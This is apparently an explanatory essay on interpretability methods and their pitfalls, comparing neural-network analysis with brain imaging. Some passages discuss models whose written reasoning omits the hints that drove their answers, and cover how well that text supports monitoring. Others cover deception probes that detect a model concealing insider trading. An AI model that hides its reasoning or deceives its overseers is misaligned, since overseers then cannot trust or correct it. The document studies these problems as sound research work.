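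Comparing all the runs avoids this problem. Across them, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. This makes it harder to use abandoned steps as a sign of quality, because a hint towards a wrong answer may lead to written reasoning with fewer visible failures.

The same team also had a model decide whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the CV. Earlier work had found that models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified tended to push the decision against an interview. Such a sentence can influence the decision even if the text never shows why the model wrote it.

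Omissions also occur without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard questions. One warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For instance, it might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary ones in these tests, but not entirely faithful.

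Research in 2026 has moved away from treating faithfulness as a fixed property of a model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that it depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the text to keep watch on a model. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its working omits a key factor, and this problem is much larger in some model families than in others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between what models write in their working and what they write in the answer. A diagram of branches made from the answer may therefore lack something that the working contains.

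## Brain-imaging analysis applied to networks

A chain of thought can omit work that a model does inside its layers, so researchers also need ways to analyse the activations. Neuroscientists have long had a similar problem with fMRI, which infers brain activity from blood oxygen. Several teams have applied the statistical methods used for fMRI to neural networks. Some separate the recorded activations into groups of units that are active together. Others compare activations on two kinds of input, or use them to predict a person's brain scan.

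### Unmixing a recording

An fMRI recording is a large table, with a row for each voxel and a column for each moment. Neuroscientists often treat it as a mixture of a few underlying signals, each of which appears in many voxels at once. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover those signals and the voxels that share them:

$$X = AS$$

$X$ is the recording, each row of $S$ is one signal over time, and $A$ holds the strength of each signal in each voxel. For a language model, units replace voxels and tokens replace moments. The invented recording below mixes two signals, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0).

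| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Weight of signal 1 | Weight of signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| T | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

ICA has to find both the signals and the weights from the activations alone, and many combinations fit. For example, signal 2 could be replaced by (2, 1, 1, 0), the sum of the original two signals, and different weights would give exactly the same activations. But whenever this new signal is at 2, signal 1 must be at 1, so the two are not independent. The original signals are independent because signal 2 is at 1 half the time, whatever the value of signal 1. ICA looks for the signals that come closest to this independence.

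A cut-off then turns the weights into groups. With a cut-off of 0.5, the group for signal 1 is P, Q and T, but with 1.5 it is only P. The researcher also chooses how many signals to look for, so finding ten groups doesn't show that the network has ten.

### Masking the groups, or everything else

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to GPT-2 and two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They recorded the output of the feed-forward step in every layer (9,216 units in GPT-2) while the models processed news, encyclopedia entries, maths and code.

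The team derived ten template groups from pooled texts, then looked for similar groups in other texts, one at a time. In GPT-2, one template had 208 matches among the encyclopedia entries. In ChatGLM3-6B, half of the templates had no matches. The team suggests that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten groups per text are too few. The standard for a match was loose, since shared units only had to make up more than 20% of the two groups combined. Two groups of 30 units would match if they had 11 in common.

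The team then adapted GPT-2 to several tasks and ablated (masked) some of the units. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for the question-answering score, which measures overlap with the right answer.

| GPT-2 task | Nothing masked | Random 15% masked | Ten groups masked | Only ten groups kept | Only 512 groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 86.1 |
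| Sentiment | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 91.6 |
| Paraphrases | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| Question answering | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 34.0 |

The ten groups contain less than 2% of the units, yet masking them did far more damage than masking a random 15%. Some groups mattered much more than others. On news topics, masking any one of six groups lowered the score by less than three points, while masking a single group of 36 units lowered it by 29. When the team kept 512 groups, between 9% and 17% of the units were enough to match the full model on these four tasks. The attention steps kept working throughout, so this doesn't mean the model needs only that share of its components.

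The results for the larger models are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B scored exactly zero on five of seven tasks when its ten groups were masked. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model had apparently stopped giving usable answers, and the zeros are weak evidence of what each group does. The comparison with random masking covers only GPT-2.

One of the successes is also doubtful. On a grammar test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.13% when intact and exactly the same with each of four different sets of units kept. About 69% of the sentences in that test are grammatical, so the model may have given the same answer every time.

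### Using the groups as a fingerprint

Groups of this kind can help identify a copied model even if nobody knows what the groups do. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, give two models the same ten texts, find 64 groups in each model and average each group's activations at every token, which gives one trace per group. They then compare every trace from one model with every trace from the other, using a rank correlation, which measures whether two traces rise and fall together regardless of their size. After averaging over the texts, they take the highest of the 4,096 correlations as the score.

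Llama 2 7B scored 0.95 for similarity to its own chat version. The chat version scored 0.83 against a maths model that developers made by training Llama 2 on another 700 billion tokens. It scored only 0.30 and 0.21 against two models with the same architecture that were trained from scratch on other data. Shuffling a model's units hardly changed the score, and removing half of its parameters still left a score of at least 0.5. The method also linked Mistral 7B, with a score of 0.57, to a model that developers built by expanding it from 32 layers to 48.

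Picking the highest of 4,096 correlations raises the score for any pair of models, so the scores for unrelated models are an essential control. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.38, while two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes scored 0.46. The gap is narrow, and the study compared few pairs. A high score is evidence of shared origin, but it doesn't show how either model solves a problem.

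### Sentences against non-words

A functional localiser is a short experiment that finds the part of a brain involved in a particular task. To find language areas, neuroscientists scan people while they read sentences and again while they read strings of made-up words, then select the voxels that respond more to sentences.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They measured each unit's preference for sentences with a t-value:

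$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{sentences}} - \bar{a}_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{sentences}}^2/240 + s_{\text{non-words}}^2/240}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the unit's average activation and $s$ is its standard deviation. If a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, then $t$ is about 5.5. The team called the 1% of units with the highest $t$ values the model's language units.

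With the language units ablated, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units ablated, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, ablating the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, and small sets of them predicted activity in the language areas of people's brains better than random units did.

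This is good evidence that the selected units matter, but not that they are specific to language. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic. But a language model receives every task as text, so ablating these units leaves it unable to do any task, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that the damage may have a simpler cause. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding those values can ruin a model. If the localiser selected such units, setting them to zero would cause severe damage even if they had nothing to do with language.

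The t-value partly answers this objection, because it doesn't depend on a unit's scale. If every activation of the unit above were 20 times larger, $t$ would still be 5.5. But units with large activations could still be among the top 1%, and random sets would usually not include them. A better control would ablate random units with equally large activations. The objection is stronger for the ICA groups, because larger activations also produce larger weights in $A$ unless researchers first put all the units on the same scale.

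Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network in another way. For each of ten tasks, they searched five models for a small set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a different prompt. The sets for different grammar and word-meaning tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another (a median of 15%) than with the sets for reasoning and factual tasks (11%). Still, a set found for one grammar or word-meaning task worked better on other tasks of those kinds than on reasoning or factual tasks. Grammar and word-meaning tasks may therefore share some mechanisms within a model without relying on a single language network.

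### Localisers for maths and for other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried a localiser for mental effort, which contrasted hard sums with easy ones. Another, for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe), contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mental effort and four of ten for theory of mind.

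A larger test by a team that included two of the same researchers was more damaging. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) covered 11 language models and five models that also take images. The team ablated the most active 1% of units, the least active 1% and random sets. Ablating the most active units did not do significantly more harm than ablating the controls on any test, and on one maths test ablating the least active units did more. Ablating units selected with sums also lowered theory-of-mind scores more than ablating units selected with false-belief stories. The team didn't retest the language localiser, whose results were much more consistent across models.

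### Scans of honesty

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues used contrasts to draw something that looks more like a brain scan. They named their method linear artificial tomography, after the imaging technique. To study honesty, they gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told it to be honest or dishonest. At each layer, they took the differences between the paired hidden states and used principal component analysis to find the main direction in which the pairs differed. They then measured how far each hidden state in a new text lay along that direction:

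$$s(\ell, t) = h_{\ell,t} \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $v_\ell$ is the direction for that layer. Colouring a grid of layers and tokens by this score produces the scan. In their examples, the colour changed when the model began to lie. They also changed how honestly the model answered by steering it along such directions.

The weak point is that the direction $v_\ell$ may not represent honesty alone. Paired prompts about honesty can also differ in tone, in the role they give the model, or in whether they contain the word "dishonest". Any of these differences could end up in $v_\ell$, and the scan would then give a high reading for a villain in a story as well as for a lie.

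Later work has moved from producing pictures to measuring how well deception can be detected. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions like those of Zou and colleagues, and on simple role-play. They tested the probes on situations such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses, but they still judged this inadequate as a robust defence. Their results support the idea that training on contrasts can find a useful signal, although, as with any probe, the model may not use that signal itself.

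### People and a network playing the same games

Researchers can also compare a network with real brain scans. Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned six people while each played Pong, Enduro (a driving game) and Space Invaders for 4.5 hours in total. They then fed the frames that each person had seen into a deep Q-network, the type of player that Zahavy and colleagues mapped, which had learned each game separately. They reduced each of its four hidden layers to 100 numbers per moment and used the resulting 400 features to predict each voxel's signal:

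$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{400} w_{v,k}\, f_k(t)$$

Here $f_k(t)$ is feature $k$ at time $t$. The researchers fitted the weights $w_{v,k}$ separately for each voxel and tested them on runs left out of the fitting.

The network predicted activity in regions that process vision, link vision to action and control movement. In all but one participant, it did better than four alternatives: the person's button presses, a simple summary of the pixels, a deep Q-network trained on a different game, and a network trained only to compress and redraw the screen. This suggests that the match depends partly on features that matter for playing that particular game. However, like the Technion maps, the comparison lacks a control network with random weights.

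In Enduro, a feature that detected cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity. In five of the six people, one of the worst predictors was a feature that detected the score display. Regions towards the back of the parietal lobe seemed not to respond to changes in the weather and time of day, which alter the whole screen but not how a person should drive.

The order of the network's layers did not match a sequence of brain regions. In Enduro and Pong, early visual regions showed no clear preference for early layers, and the third layer contributed strongly in every region. Cross and colleagues suggest that a deeper network might show such a sequence. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, a later study of arcade play, compared three deep Q-networks and reported parallels with the brain's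 hierarchical processing.

A successful prediction shows that the brain activity and the network's features contain related information. In Pong, for example, both carry the positions of the ball and paddles. But the regression would work just as well if the network used the ball's position to estimate future reward and a brain region used it to direct the eyes. The experiment didn't alter the network or the brain, so it can't show that the two choose moves by the same procedure.

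### Which methods preserve the order of steps?

Most of these methods identify which units take part in a kind of task, or what information they carry. A localiser records one number per unit for each sentence or story. It can show which layers contain the selected units, but not the order in which they affected an answer. The comparison with people can't distinguish the steps of a decision either, because the scanner took one image per second, and a game can go through many frames in that time.

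ICA preserves order along the text, since each row of $S$ runs from token to token. But Liu, Gao and colleagues pooled all the layers, so their signals don't show how a group's activity developed from layer to layer within a token. Only the contrast scans of Zou and colleagues cover both layers and tokens, and they track only the concept the researcher chose in advance. To look for dead ends, a researcher would need pairs of runs that differ only in whether the model drops a candidate answer, then test whether steering along the resulting direction makes the model drop a candidate.

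## Why a picture of activity does not give the reason for a result

In one of the chess puzzles described earlier, Leela could have forced mate by capturing on f1, but it retreated its queen to c8. Someone who asks why it retreated could be asking any of three questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: which events inside the network produced the retreat, what consideration those events represented, or why training produced a network that works this way.

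To find which events produced an output, researchers have to change them and see whether the output changes. A readout placed the reversal in Leela's last two layers, but it couldn't show what caused the reversal because it doesn't change anything in the run. Cutting the look-ahead weight made the winning move even less likely, which shows that whatever passed through that weight had supported the move.

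We need to examine more than one position to work out what the events represent. Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers favour safe play. If so, the same events should occur in other positions where safety is at stake and not in positions where it isn't. Changing the events should also alter choices between safe and risky moves more than it alters other choices.

A recording of the finished network can't show why training produced a particular behaviour. The best test is to train the network again with one thing changed. When Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to HRM's training, it stopped failing on simple Sudokus. Nobody has reported a comparable test on Leela, so the idea that training on ordinary positions made it play safe is still a guess.

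### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists have argued for years about how much a picture of activity can explain. The best-known warning is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), by Bennett, Baird and colleagues. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

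They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if noise alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 tests. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues report an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at that threshold, noise alone should make about 130 of them look active. The team also required clusters of at least three active voxels, but this gave little protection against noise. Neighbouring voxels have similar noise, partly because researchers smooth the images, so false positives tend to occur in groups.

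The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% across 130,000 voxels would require a threshold of about one in 2.6 million for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No active voxels remained with either correction, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. Such corrections were already standard in the software, but about a quarter of the 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one.

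The salmon test only compared photographs with rest, so even in a living person it could not have shown which emotion, if any, the photographs called to mind. Yet *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the salmon's active voxels as predictive of social emotions.

### From activity back to thought

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) examines reverse inference, in which neuroscientists conclude from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is occurring. This inference is not logically valid because, even if earlier studies show that a region becomes active when people use language, other things may activate it too.

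Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference:

$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process}) + P(\text{active} \mid \text{no process})\,P(\text{no process})}$$

Poldrack applied it to Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If a task has a 50% chance of involving language, activity in Broca's area raises that chance to 69%. If the starting chance is only 20%, activity raises it to 36%, so the task still probably doesn't involve language.

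Smaller regions gave somewhat stronger evidence. Activity in a cube 4 mm wide multiplied the odds that an experiment involved language by 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide. These figures depend on how the database labelled each experiment, and its categories were coarse.

The problem persisted outside scientific journals. In 2011, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the New York Times to object to an article about people's love for their iPhones. The article relied on activity in the insular cortex, but that activity could reflect several different mental processes.

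Readers may make the same inference from a picture of a network's "honesty". The deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested is far more selective than Broca's area. But suppose it still flags at least 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones in a set of 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. It would flag at least 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

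Poldrack had to rely on other people's experiments, but researchers studying a neural network can measure for themselves how selective a unit or direction is. They still have to test it on inputs that include the likely alternatives, such as honest discussions of lying for an honesty direction.

### Random networks with plausible explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, lists several methods that give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

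The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the hidden states over each sentence and applied principal component analysis to each layer. Several of the directions correlated with whether the review was positive, and the correlations were significant at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expect that a correction would remove these weak correlations.

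A probe trained on the same layers also predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because random layers scramble the input without erasing it. "Terrible" still produces a different hidden state from "wonderful", and the probe can learn to distinguish them.

A fairer baseline for a probe is therefore its score on random networks, not the score from guessing. The paper proposes a test that repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network:

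$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If seven of 100 match it, $\hat{p}$ is 8/101, or 0.079, which is too high to meet the 5% threshold.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. The random versions kept the trained word vectors, which explained about 45% of the variance before any layer had run. After the last random layer, the figure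 was about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so training had added some geographical information or made it easier to read.

BERT may have learned something about sentiment even though the sentiment result was not significant. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation is too strong. The test limits the chance of a false positive to 5% per use, but repeated testing raises the overall chance, as it did with the salmon. Someone who tested 12 layers separately could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent.

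### Saliency maps and sparse features

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of saliency map for image classifiers. They randomised a trained network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. Gradient maps, the kind that the Technion team drew for its Atari players, changed substantially. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training.

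Some other maps also kept the outline of the object, although their positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. The methods that produce these maps multiply each pixel by a gradient. A black pixel has the value zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient is. A white digit on a black background therefore stays visible even if the weights are meaningless.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise them. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

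A method can fail these checks on one task and pass them on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original checks, passed on this task. Its maps for trained networks highlighted the right object and looked different from those for a random network. Passing can show that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that a researcher has interpreted it correctly. Gradient maps pass the original checks, yet one was the basis for the doubtful claim that a Seaquest player mistook divers for enemies.

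Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar control to the features that sparse autoencoders find. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model then described each feature from examples of text that activated it. To score each description, the describing model judged whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

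In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a further control, a trained model received a new random vector every time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent code. Scores then fell to near chance, which suggests that the random models scored well because they preserved the words' identities.

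The features in trained and random models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which the team measured using entropy. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight city names has an entropy of three bits. Entropy increased in later layers of trained models, as it would if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. A high score for a feature's description is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature, but also measuring abstraction can reveal a difference between trained and random models.

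### One unused unit and two redundant ones

Random controls test whether training produced a piece of information, but not whether the network uses it. Two toy networks show why it can be hard to determine whether information is used. Each network's task is to identify the brighter of two patches of light. As before, a unit outputs zero if its sum is negative.

The idle-unit network has three units: L = left, R = right and D = right − left. It outputs "right" if R − L is above zero and "left" otherwise. D is not connected to the output. The two-route network has two units, E and F, each equal to right − left. It outputs "right" if E + F is above zero.

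Both networks answer correctly on all four inputs: (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 5) and (5, 3). The table shows how many of the four a probe gets right using the best single cut-off on a unit's activation, and how many the network gets right after ablation.

| Network | Unit | Correct answers from the probe | Correct answers after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-unit | L | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Idle-unit | R | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
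| Idle-unit | D | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Two-route | E | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Two-route | F | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the idle-unit network, the probe scores highest on the only unit that doesn't affect the output. Ablation avoids this mistake but is misleading in the two-route network, where ablating E or F alone makes that unit look as irrelevant as D. Ablating both shows that the network needs at least one of them, because the output is then always "left", which is correct for two of the four inputs.

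Patching can also distinguish D from E. Both networks output "left" on the input (2, 1). If a researcher copies D = 1 from a run on (1, 2), the idle-unit network still outputs "left". If they copy E = 1 instead, the two-route network outputs "right".

These tests are easy here because we know which units to try. Liu and colleagues recorded 9,216 units in GPT-2, which form about 42 million pairs and 130 billion groups of three. Redundancy may also explain why Rodrigues and Kang could remove HRM's information about Sudoku conflicts with so little effect.

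### Too little evidence, or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes these two sources of ambiguity. Underspecification means the evidence fits several explanations. If a researcher only records the idle-unit network, the explanations "it reads D" and "it compares L with R" fit every run equally well. Overdetermination means the network contains several causes, such as E and F, that are each sufficient for the output.

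The paper's main remedy for underspecification is to restrict the explanations a method may choose from, for example by preferring simple ones. Ablation is a better remedy in the idle-unit network, where preferring simplicity would favour the wrong answer because reading D takes one unit and comparing L with R takes two.

For overdetermination, the paper recommends asking more questions of the network. It scores an explanation $e$ by its average error:

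$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a test chosen from a stated set, $q(\text{network})$ is the real result, $S_e(q)$ is the result the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The paper works through an example of a network much like the two-route one.

The output of the two-route network could depend on E alone, on F alone, or on both. All three explanations predict the output perfectly on the four ordinary inputs, so choosing the smallest would rule out the correct one, "both", and leave a tie between E and F. Four more tests set E or F to 1 separately on each of the two inputs where the left patch is brighter, and the network outputs "right" every time. "E alone" fails both tests on F, so it is wrong in 2 of the 8 cases, an error of 0.25. "F alone" has the same error, and "both" has none.

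Real networks can have many more candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability researchers' standards guarantee a single explanation for a given behaviour. According to the Dead Salmons paper, exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations, and many remained after the researchers kept only small circuits that reproduced the behaviour.

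The paper therefore asks researchers to state which behaviour they are explaining, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how much error and uncertainty remain. They should also compare their results with suitable controls, such as random networks, partly trained networks and shuffled labels. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report them all. The paper exempts exploratory work, where a picture can suggest an idea without proving it.

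### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor nearly identical to the one in the Atari console. They could record the state of all 3,510 transistors, and alter any of them, while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

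Removing one transistor at a time stopped all three games from starting in 1,560 cases, had no effect in 1,565, and affected only one or two of the games in the other 385. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails to start if it happens to need the missing operation, so it would be naive to call any of those 385 "Donkey Kong transistors".

Recordings of the chip's activity were no more reliable. The switching rates of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although their function was not directly related to brightness. Averaging activity within regions of the chip, roughly as fMRI does in a brain, produced rhythms that looked like real brain signals but revealed little about how information flowed.

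Another analysis reduced all the activity to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. A different analysis inferred that one region influenced another if past activity in the first predicted later activity in the second. It found some true connections and missed others. None of the methods produced the explanation engineering students learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and uses the result to change what it has stored.

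The choice of experiment explains part of the failure. Starting a game uses many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also warn against assuming that brains work like processors. A trained network also differs from a processor, because nobody designed its internal parts and it may not have as tidy an explanation.

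### What full access can settle

Defenders of interpretability can reply that networks allow exact recordings, repeated runs and interventions that brain imaging does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that this puts the field in a better position than other sciences, partly because researchers can build a random control whenever they need one.

Access to a system's activity isn't enough to explain its results. Jonas and Kording had full access to a microprocessor, and their analyses still didn't explain how it processed information. Access helps most when researchers have rival explanations and can find an intervention that would give a different result under each. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California inside a language model, the state capital it named changed too, which would not have happened if the model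 had ignored those features.

An intervention can change a network's answer without showing how the network normally produces it. Suppose the idle-unit network had a fourth unit that was zero on every possible input but had a strong connection to the output. Setting that unit to 5 could change the answer, even though it never contributes to the answer in a normal run. Copying values from real runs avoids this mistake. The Dead Salmons paper cites a subtler version, in which patching a chosen part of the hidden state activates a different pathway from the one under study.

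An incomplete explanation can also be useful. Steering Leela away from safe play recovered most of the lost chess solutions in a test set. Someone who only wants to correct the error may not need to know whether the steering direction represents safety, aggression or a mixture of the two. But it matters if they want to predict what else the correction will change, such as which previously solved puzzles Leela will now fail.

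Full access to a finished network helps least with the question of what in its training caused a behaviour. Copies saved during training can show when the behaviour appeared, but to find the cause, researchers usually have to change the training and run it again. Ren and Liu were able to do this because HRM is small. Retraining a large language model would cost far more, and outsiders often don't have its training data.
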